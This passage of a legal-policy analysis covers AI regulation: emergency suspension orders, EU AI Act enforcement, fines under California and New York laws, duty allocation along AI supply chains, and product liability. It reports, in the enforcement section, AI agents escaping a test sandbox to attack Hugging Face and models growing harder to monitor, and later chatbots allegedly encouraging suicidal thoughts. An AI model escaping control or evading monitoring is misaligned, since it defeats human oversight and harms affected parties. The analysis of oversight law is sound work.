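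An AI law might combine these safeguards as follows, with invented time limits:

> The office may order a developer to suspend a named use of a named model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the use creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or serious damage to critical infrastructure, and that no narrower order would work. The order must state those grounds. It expires after 72 hours unless a judge extends it, and each extension may last no more than 14 days. The developer may appeal immediately but must comply in the meantime. The office must publish its reasons within 60 days, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

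If an order to stop names the use it prohibits, officials can halt a hacking experiment without cutting off a hospital that uses the same model to write letters. Review by a judge after three days makes a politically motivated order harder to sustain. The judge would need an independent technical adviser, because without one, the court would probably defer to whichever side sounded more expert.

### From questions to removal from the market

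The EU has the most developed set of enforcement powers. Its regulator for general-purpose models is the European Commission, acting through its AI Office. The Commission can respond to a suspected breach in increasingly forceful ways:

1. It asks the provider for documents and information.
2. It evaluates the model itself or appoints experts to do so.
3. It tells the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a serious systemic risk that the evaluation has uncovered. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.
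4. It has the provider restrict access to the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a required measure. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

This gradual approach lets the regulator correct its own mistakes, since a worrying report may have an innocent explanation. But it takes time, so it does not replace an emergency power. The Commission also needs to know when to escalate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warn that the most demanding EU duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power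 and test results.

Responsibility is more divided in the American states. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and must do so in court. AB 1 would let the office act directly in an emergency. New York has created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, or DIGIT, to oversee large frontier developers. Chip Dispatch reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. A regulator with its own technical staff can better question a framework than one that has to rely on the company's explanation.

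### What the fines amount to

The maximum penalties differ greatly. The table shows each one for a developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion. The last column shows how long the developer would take to bring in revenue equal to the penalty.

| Law | Maximum fine | Amount | Share of turnover | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | $1.2 billion | 3% | 11 days |
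| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $3 million | 0.0075% | 39 minutes |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |

California would have to prove 1,200 violations, each warranting the maximum penalty, to match the largest EU fine. New York has the same maximum for a first violation.

Suppose another month of testing a model would cost the developer $500 million in profit. Skipping the tests would break the law, and the developer thinks it would have a 50% chance of being caught. Under the EU's maximum fine, the expected penalty is $600 million, so the developer saves money by testing. Under SB 53's maximum, the expected penalty is $500,000, a thousandth of the cost of the delay. That fine gives the developer almost no reason to comply, though it may still do so because a violation can damage its reputation and attract lawsuits.

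Unlike a fixed sum, a fine set as a percentage of revenue keeps up with a company's growth. But a regulator may hesitate to impose a huge fine for a late document, so a law also needs smaller penalties. According to Lifland and colleagues, SB 27 would set daily fines for each violation of up to $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, with the percentage still blank. If legislators chose 0.1%, the developer in the example would face up to $40 million a day and would reach the EU maximum after 30 days. Daily fines give a company a strong reason to fix a problem quickly, but they are less useful against a single reckless decision that is over within a day.

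Large fines also have limits, because a company that expects to win a race worth hundreds of billions of dollars may treat a $1.2 billion fine as a cost of competing, and one close to bankruptcy may not be able to pay. In both cases, a court order that stops the dangerous activity is more effective.

### Enforcement so far

By late November the Commission had requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The open letter urged the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines.

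New York opened its registration portal for the RAISE Act on 10 November. Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, and the state can take action against any that do not. Chip Dispatch reports that a spokesperson declined to give details about that action. Registration is a modest step, but a developer that thinks it is exempt must now be ready to defend that view, which companies did not have to do under New York's earlier AI law.

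Federal officials have relied on consumer law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, so it did not need a new AI law. It generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company breaks that order.

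California has gone furthest, with its attorney general, Rob Bonta, suing OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than frontier AI. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

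OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. A spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The company also said it had cooperated constructively with Attorney General Bonta. Bonta disagrees, and complains that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

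The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. The developer in the example would earn $2,500 in about two seconds. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one violation for each of the 700 agents, the two defendants together would owe at most $3.5 million. If it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated largely by counting individual marketing communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

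The other remedies Bonta seeks may matter more. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and SB 53's penalties include nothing comparable. White reports that Bonta's office is also monitoring developers' compliance with SB 53.

Consumer law is an awkward way to enforce AI safety. Deception claims are strongest against companies that have made specific safety promises, which gives companies another reason to promise little. Unfairness and nuisance claims do not depend on a promise, but a judge must decide months after the agents escaped, and without an official standard, how secure the sandbox should have been.

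## Dividing duties along the supply chain

OpenAI designed the test, built the sandbox and trained the models that attacked Hugging Face, so California had little doubt about which company to sue. Most AI products involve several companies, whose choices can together cause harm even when each choice was reasonable.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk from surgery. An anaesthesia adviser and a ward monitor both use that score, and the monitor raises the alarm sooner for high-risk patients. A fourth system uses the monitor's output to help allocate beds. The vendor of the risk estimator releases a routine update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the scores mean, so the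 ward monitor may miss patients it would previously have flagged, even though its own vendor has changed nothing.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see of its supply chain. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps the companies one step beyond them. Assessing a model's risk properly requires knowing both how the developer built it and how people use it, and often nobody knows enough about both.

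System prompts are written instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything. Several companies in a chain can each add their own, and *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each sees only what it wrote. If one company tells the model to keep its answers short and another tells it to include every safety warning, neither can predict what the user will read.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the organisation using the AI. A supplier may keep the risk secret for commercial reasons, may not know that it has created one, or may supply a part that becomes dangerous only when combined with others. A duty to share information helps only with secrecy. To find the other risks, suppliers have to test their own parts better and someone has to test the finished product.

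Legislators also have little evidence about real supply chains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that researchers had written a good deal about the concept but had documented much less about which organisations depend on which.

### Where to place a duty

Four questions help to decide which company should have a duty:

- Who can change whatever causes the harm?
- Who knows about the danger, or could find out?
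- Who can afford the precaution?
- Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Suppose a model misreads dates written with the day first, reading 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. The developer can fix this once for $5 million. Otherwise, each of the 1,000 organisations using the model can build its own check for $50,000, or $50 million in total. Requiring the developer to fix the error would therefore save $45 million.

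A legal duty on the developer to correct the fault removes the need for deployers to negotiate a correction. In theory they might manage without the duty, because each could pay the developer $5,000 towards the correction and still save $45,000. But 1,000 organisations would have to find each other and agree, each would do better by letting the others pay, and some would not know about the fault.

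The answer changes if the fault affects fewer organisations. If only 60 of the 1,000 use day-first dates, their own checks cost $3 million in total, less than the developer's correction. The two approaches cost the same at 100 organisations. Dividing the work is sometimes best. If the developer's correction removed most of the errors and each of the 1,000 deployers needed a $5,000 check for the rest, the total would be $10 million, a fifth of the cost of leaving everything to the deployers.

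The company that can fix a fault most cheaply is often not the first to notice it. A hospital receptionist will see a wrong appointment long before the model's developer does. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, therefore argues that companies need ways to pass problems back up the chain to the supplier best able to fix them. In the hospital example, the law would need to require deployers to report the fault and the developer to correct it.

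The party that controls a risk may not be the one that can afford to reduce it. A two-person company that fine-tunes away a model's safeguards controls the danger but can't afford much testing. The cloud provider whose computers it rents could easily afford it but may know nothing about the change. If the law puts the duty on the cloud provider, the small company has less reason to be careful. If the law requires expensive testing from the small company, the company may ignore the law or close. Brown warns that small businesses selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk in their products.

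Duties should usually fall on the party with control. Ability to pay is more useful for deciding how demanding a duty should be and how much help larger suppliers must give. Suppliers' duties should not excuse the organisation that uses the AI, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* also argues. Otherwise a hospital could buy a poor product, ignore obvious errors and blame the vendor.

### What each company can know and do

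A cloud provider knows who rents its chips, how many they use and for how long. It normally cannot see what a customer's model is doing, and customers with confidential data would not want it to. It can check customers' identities, secure its data centres and cut off a customer when an authority lawfully orders it to. Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2023 that AI services made few if any checks on who their customers were or what they intended, and suggested "know your customer" rules like those for banks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply so many AI supply chains that applying such rules to them alone would cover much of the market. A duty to judge whether each customer's model was safe would go too far, because it would require the provider to inspect customers' work.

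A data supplier should know where its data came from, whether it had permission to use it and how workers labelled it. The supplier can correct a dataset for future buyers but can't remove the data from a model already trained on it, so it matters that its description of the data is accurate when it hands the data over. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an earlier study of the pages describing 11,682 popular datasets on Hugging Face, which found that only 3.47% of the pages described the source data.

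The model developer controls the original training. Kainos' *Eight recommendations on future regulation of highly capable AI models* (2024) gives the example of a model that works better for educated native speakers of American English than for other people. The developer can reduce this gap with more representative training data, while a customer can do much less. Kainos builds products on other companies' models, so it benefits if the law puts duties on its suppliers, but its example is good. However, a developer can't foresee every use of its model and may never learn that a hospital is using it to book operations.

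Some model hosts offer weights for download, as Hugging Face does, while others run models on their own computers for customers. The operator of a download site knows who uploaded a model and can label it or take it down, but cannot control copies people have already downloaded. A company that runs the model can keep logs, filter requests and switch the model off, so it can reasonably have more duties.

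A company that fine-tunes a model knows what data it added and can compare the model before and after. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how such companies can increase risk by making a model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, sometimes by accident. For example, training a model to be more helpful with chemistry questions may also make it less likely to refuse a question about chemical weapons. The fine-tuning company should at least repeat the relevant safety tests afterwards, but it may not know how the original developer ran them. Aviation has a sensible rule that a company modifying a certified aircraft needs approval for the modification but does not have to certify the whole aircraft again.

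The product builder chooses the model, writes the prompts and decides which tools and records the product can access. It is usually the first company able to test all of these together, so it should have a duty to do so. It can also refuse to use a model it knows too little about. Kainos has sometimes built a simpler model from scratch because the makers of existing ones had published too little information.

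The deployer knows whom the product affects and under what conditions staff use it. It can train staff, restrict the product to suitable tasks, keep a manual alternative ready and report errors. A hospital, for example, should not have to examine how a model was trained, but it should notice if patients keep arriving on the wrong day.

### How duties move in the EU

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to send their documentation to companies building on those models, even if those companies have not asked for it, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

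For high-risk systems, the main duties can also move from one company to another. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

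A company can meet the last condition without training a model. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general chat system and writes instructions that make it rank job applicants. The new purpose alone makes the company a provider. CERRE is less sure about a business that gives all its employees a general assistant, which some recruiters then use to compare candidates. It warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Apple and Microsoft supported CERRE's project, and both have a commercial interest in easy rules for their customers. The warning is still fair, because an employer that only uses a model to summarise CVs can do little to document how the model works.

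Cobbe and colleagues criticised an early draft of the Act for placing duties about training and testing on companies that had done neither. They thought such companies might just pretend to comply. The current text partly addresses this problem. The original provider stops being the provider of that system, but must cooperate with the new provider. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that this includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing where relevant.

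The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that does so anyway takes on the provider's duties without any right to this help. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance that gives sellers another reason to include such a clause. The Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its seller presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not exclude high-risk uses. The clause could therefore become standard in software contracts, even for products that sellers expect customers to use in hospitals and recruitment.

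A supplier whose model, tool or service goes into a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Mayer Brown gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products.

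### When a modified model gets a new provider

A fine-tuned model may differ so much from the original that it needs its own documentation and risk assessment. The AI Act does not specify when this happens, so the European Commission (2025) proposed a test in its guidelines on general-purpose models. Under this test, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

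For the earlier example of a model with 200 billion parameters, the threshold is

(3.6 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

A fine-tune of 10²² operations is 1,200 times too small to reach the threshold. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, it would use about 8 billion tokens, while reaching the threshold would take 10 trillion. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the company in effect crosses the threshold only if it trains the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer did.

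If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the general threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to modify the example model would become a provider if it couldn't work out that figure, but would stay below the threshold if it could. Developers often keep the figure secret, which can leave a customer with extra duties.

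A new provider normally has to document only its modification and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission and fulfil all the duties for such models. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet the test, and described it as mainly a rule for the future.

The test's main weakness is that a dangerous modification, such as removing a model's refusals, can take a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission's broader wording about a significant change in systemic risk might cover this, but its FAQ describes the exception as applying "specifically" above one third. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Until it does, a company that removes safeguards using little compute will probably assume that it is exempt.

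Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with companies that modify another developer's model. A legislature could regulate these companies directly, require the original developer to guard against harmful modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. Direct regulation would reach the company making the change, but there are many such companies and most make harmless changes. A duty on the original developer is easier to enforce, though it may lead the developer to forbid useful modifications. Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for everyone and duties on the original developer, then adding targeted duties for modifying companies where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

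The targeted duties could depend on what a modification does instead of how much compute it uses. For example, a law could require new safety tests from any company that deliberately weakens a frontier model's safeguards or trains it on specialised material about pathogens or hacking. A company that trains the same model on a hospital's booking codes would not have to run these tests.

### Where the American state laws stop

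The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois place almost no duties on cloud providers, hosts, product builders or deployers. SB 53 also does not cover a company that uses 10²² operations to fine-tune someone else's frontier model, because the company's own training compute is far below the threshold.

SB 53 also has no equivalent of the EU's requirement that developers give documentation to builders. A product builder in California can read the developer's public transparency report, but is unlikely to learn from it about a flaw such as misreading dates. To learn more, the builder has to negotiate with the developer.

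This narrow scope suits laws about catastrophic harm, much of which the developer is best placed to prevent, and it spares thousands of small companies from having to work out whether they are covered. But it leaves a gap when another company removes the developer's safeguards. The developer may have complied fully with SB 53, and the company that created the danger has no duties under it.

California's AI Transparency Act, which covers the labelling of AI-generated images, video and audio, uses suppliers' contracts to pass a duty down the supply chain. Large providers must contractually require their licensees to keep the labelling function, and must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. A frontier law could use the same method for safeguards, at least where the developer still controls access to the model.

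### Open weights

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. It can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. It also has no record of what people ask the model and may not know who is running it. The developer should therefore do most of its safety work before release. It should test the model after deliberately trying to fine-tune away the safeguards, because someone else will probably try the same thing.

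The Commission treats the company that uploads a model as its provider, even if another company hosts the download site. Taking the model down stops new downloads from that site but does not affect existing copies. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a notice retiring two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, partly to prepare for the AI Act. People who had already downloaded them could keep using them.

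Whoever runs a copy of a model takes over control of it from the developer, and should take on some of the developer's duties too. A hospital that runs open weights on its own computers can stop the model immediately, keep patient data in the building and refuse updates until it has tested them. These are safety advantages over a service that another company can change overnight. In return, the hospital or its contractor has to install security fixes and watch for warnings about the model.

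Under the EU rules, a foreign developer can clearly exclude the EU from the places where people may distribute or use its model. If a European company puts the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, and it has to document training that it did not carry out and may know little about. This gives European companies a good reason to avoid such models, but a small company that doesn't read the licence closely could take on these duties without noticing.

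Britain has a similar problem with enforcement. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that Chinese developers were releasing more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt. A British regulator could more easily act against a British host of such a model, or a company selling a product based on it, than against the Chinese developer. However, neither the host nor the seller could correct the original training.

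### Contracts that push risk downstream

Large AI providers often offer smaller customers take-it-or-leave-it contracts. Cobbe and colleagues describe how providers use these contracts to claim a minor legal role. Under EU data protection law, for instance, a provider may call itself a "processor" that only follows its customer's instructions, although it designed the model and largely determines what the model does. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that the facts count for more than the contract, but a small customer would still need a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation to prove the provider's actual role.

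An AI contract might contain terms like these, written here as an invented example:

> The customer is responsible for all outputs and must test the service before using it. The provider may change the model at any time without notice.

Each sentence may look acceptable by itself. Together they make the customer responsible for testing a model that may be different the next morning. A fairer version, with invented time limits, would be:

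> The provider will give 30 days' notice before changing the model and keep the old version available for a further 60 days. It will tell the customer about serious known faults within five days. The customer will test the service in its own setting and report serious errors within five days.

If a security flaw made the old version dangerous, the provider would need to be able to change it sooner.

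A hospital group with dozens of sites may be able to negotiate terms like these, but a single clinic probably can't. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and some of their suppliers. A legislature could instead make a few terms compulsory, such as notice of changes and disclosure of known faults, and leave the rest to negotiation. The EU's Data Act already makes some unfair terms about data unenforceable when one business imposes them on another.

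Compliance with compulsory terms also needs checking. Brown recounts a Brazilian police investigation into gold that companies had mined illegally on indigenous land. The gold may have ended up in phones and games consoles, even though the technology companies that made them had codes of conduct for suppliers. An AI provider can similarly promise in a contract to report faults and then not report them.

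### Agents and linked systems

An AI agent can bring companies into a supply chain without their planning it. A hospital's scheduling agent might email a laboratory, order a taxi for a patient and exchange messages with the taxi company's agent. The laboratory and the taxi company have no contract with the model's developer and may not know which model they are dealing with.

The EU rule on changing a system's purpose assumes that somebody decides to change it. CERRE points out that an agent connected to an organisation's systems might take on high-risk work without anyone assigning it. If a hospital tells an agent to reduce waiting times, the agent might start ranking patients by how ill they seem. The Commission's draft guidelines partly address this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they extend the high-risk rules to connected systems and agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk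 purpose. This helps classify the system but does not determine which of several companies should have prevented the problem.

The deployer usually has the most practical control, because it decides which accounts and records the agent can use. A hospital, for example, can let the agent book rooms but not change a patient's priority. The product builder should make such limits possible and keep logs that connect each action to the agent and the organisation using it. Under Commission guidelines on transparency, an agent dealing with people must disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for. The same information would help a taxi company know whom to call when an agent orders 50 cars.

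Someone also needs to check linked systems after an update. In CERRE's hospital example, the risk estimator's vendor had planned the change in advance, so the update probably would not count as a substantial modification. The law could require that vendor to warn the hospital that the estimator's scores would change. It could also require the hospital to retest the connected systems with help from their vendors, because only the hospital is certain to know that all four are connected.

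### Who owes what for a hospital scheduling agent

In this example, which uses the figures from the earlier ones, a developer trains a model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and offers it to the public and to businesses in California and the EU. A specialist company fine-tunes it on past booking records from a data supplier, using 10²² operations. A software company turns the result into an agent that reads referral letters, sends patients messages and books appointments. A hospital uses the agent, which runs on a cloud provider's computers. The agent does not decide how urgently anyone needs treatment, so it is probably not high-risk under EU law.

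| Company | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Protect patient data under data protection law | Nothing under SB 53; medical privacy law if it handles patient records |
| Data supplier | Have a lawful basis for sharing any personal data in the records | Medical privacy law, if the records identify patients |
| Model developer | Notify the Commission, document the model, publish a data summary, have a copyright policy, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Nothing under SB 53, because the model is below 10²⁶; a training-data summary under AB 2013 |
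| Fine-tuning company | No duties as a model provider; data protection law for the booking records | Nothing under SB 53; possibly a training-data summary under AB 2013 |
| Software company | Make the agent disclose that it is AI and whom it acts for; protect patient data | Nothing under SB 53; probably a training-data summary if patients use the agent |
| Hospital | Main responsibility for patients' data | Medical privacy law; a notice on AI-written messages that contain clinical information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them |

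AB 2013 covers companies that substantially modify an AI system for public use, including by fine-tuning it. It does not count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so a version used only by the hospital's doctors would probably be exempt. California's rule on AI-written messages excludes ordinary scheduling, so a message that only offers a patient an appointment time does not need a notice that AI wrote it, but one that also discusses test results does.

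Small changes to the facts would change who has which duties. If the developer had used 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, it would be a frontier developer under SB 53, and the other companies' duties under that law would stay the same. If the software company sold the agent to rank emergency patients by urgency, the company would be the provider of a high-risk system under EU law from December 2027. It would then need a written agreement with the fine-tuning company, and the hospital would have to follow the instructions for use, have trained staff oversee the agent and keep its logs. If the hospital itself changed the agent's use to ranking patients, the hospital would become the provider.

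The EU rules leave a gap at the fine-tuning company as long as the agent is outside the high-risk category. The original developer must document the original model, but the fine-tuning company is far below the threshold for documenting its changes. Unless the software company has negotiated for more, it may therefore have good information about the original model but not about the fine-tuned version it uses.

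Now suppose the agent misreads day-first dates and patients miss their appointments. The hospital would probably notice first, and the software company could add a check for its own customers. The original developer could spend $5 million to correct the fault for everyone. But misread dates are not a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53 and are probably not a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, so neither law clearly requires the developer to correct the fault.

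## Who pays when harm occurs

Suppose a patient in the hospital example misses a scan because the agent misread the date, and her cancer spreads before anyone notices. The frontier laws give her no money for treatment, but she may still be able to sue under civil liability law, which makes whoever is responsible for harm compensate the victim.

A regulator can stop a danger before it hurts anyone, but only if someone has foreseen it and written a suitable rule. A court can hold a developer liable for a fault that no rule mentions, but usually only after the fault has hurt someone. The prospect of a lawsuit also gives developers a reason to prevent harm. Correcting the date error would cost the developer $5 million, so it saves money by correcting the error if it expects to owe patients more than that. Regulation also helps victims in court, because the logs and incident reports it requires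 can become their evidence.

Negligence makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes them pay even if they were careful. Product liability makes manufacturers, and sometimes sellers, pay for harm caused by defective products, often on a strict basis. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole sum from any one responsible party, which can then try to recover the others' shares.

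### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*).

A directive works through national laws, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for passing them. If a country misses the deadline, its courts generally cannot apply the directive directly against a private company, but they must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial software update creates a new product. A model released in October 2026 could therefore come under the new rules after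 a major update in 2027.

Liability under the directive is strict. The patient has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. A company cannot avoid liability by listing every possible fault in a warning. If it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

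She could sue several companies in the chain:

- the software company, as the manufacturer of the agent;
- the model developer or the fine-tuning company, as the manufacturer of a component, if its part was defective and made the agent defective;
- the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU;
- a distributor, if it fails to identify a liable company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of her asking.

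The hospital is not on this list because it only uses the agent, so she would have to sue it under national law, usually for negligence. The hospital would be on the list if it had built or substantially modified the agent. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product is liable for its defects.

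The directive makes her case easier to prove. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, subject to trade-secret protections. The court presumes the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

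The last step may matter most for AI, because nobody can yet trace most of a model's mistakes to a particular flaw in its weights. The directive lists having to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of such complexity.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive left open

The product rules cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data. They do not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy, discrimination or damage to property used only for work, so Ms Smith, the job applicant whom the recruitment tool wrongly rejected, could not claim compensation under them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the new rules, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will have to pay for injuries, but not for money the agent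 loses.

A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Damage caused by an unreleased model that escapes from a test may therefore fall outside the directive.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including claims against deployers and claims for discrimination. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Victims whose claims fall outside the product rules now depend on each country's ordinary law, usually without such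 disclosure orders or presumptions.

Recent incidents have revived the argument over liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. In an October debate, Socialists and Greens called for new liability legislation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development, which could close the gap for unreleased models. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules.

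Kokalari's answer does little for victims, because the AI Act lets authorities act against companies but gives an injured person no right to compensation. A better argument would rely on national negligence law, which may be good enough for a simple claim against a hospital whose staff ignored an obvious error. That argument is less convincing when the claimant has to prove how a model went wrong.

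Britain is outside the new EU rules. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the EU's old directive and does not clearly cover software supplied online. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed "inadequate liability and redress mechanisms" among ten critical gaps in British AI safety policy.

### Who can sue in the United States

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a victim cannot sue a developer simply for violating it. SB 53 preserves the rights victims have under other laws, and employees covered by its whistleblower rules can sue over retaliation. New York's RAISE Act gives no private right to sue either, and Illinois courts rarely infer such a right from a regulatory law that does not grant one.

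A violation might still help a victim in an ordinary negligence case. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law, the breach caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. Someone hurt in a catastrophic cyberattack could argue that the developer had broken its own safety framework. This argument would do little to help the patient who missed her scan, because SB 53 is about catastrophes.

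Many victims would prefer to rely on strict product liability, so American courts have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes an early case, brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after allegedly becoming obsessed with chatbots from Character A.I. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case. The court treated the app as a product because her claims were about its design, not the ideas it expressed.

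AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* highlights another part of the ruling, in which the court also let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component, its language model. The court decided only that the claims were strong enough to continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence.

Courts may disagree about whether a chatbot is a product or a service. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two 2023 rulings on social media. A California state court found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal court examined each feature separately. The question is now before a judge in San Francisco, where twelve lawsuits allege that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, in some cases by encouraging suicidal thoughts. OpenAI calls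 ChatGPT "a software-based service". *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes one such suit, in which the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that failed to perform safely.

Companies also argue that the claims are about speech. Google did so in May 2026 in a case over the suicide of a user of its Gemini chatbot, as MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, most injury claims will fail, including those for negligence. The Florida court was not prepared to hold that the First Amendment protects it. The argument also fits a conversation about death better than a misread appointment date, which looks less like speech.

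Even a product liability claim may fail if the law doesn't cover the type of harm. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a federal ruling that rejected claims that online platforms had caused addiction, because New York law requires physical injury. People who suffer other kinds of harm need to sue under other laws. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation suit against Google over false statements by its Bard chatbot.

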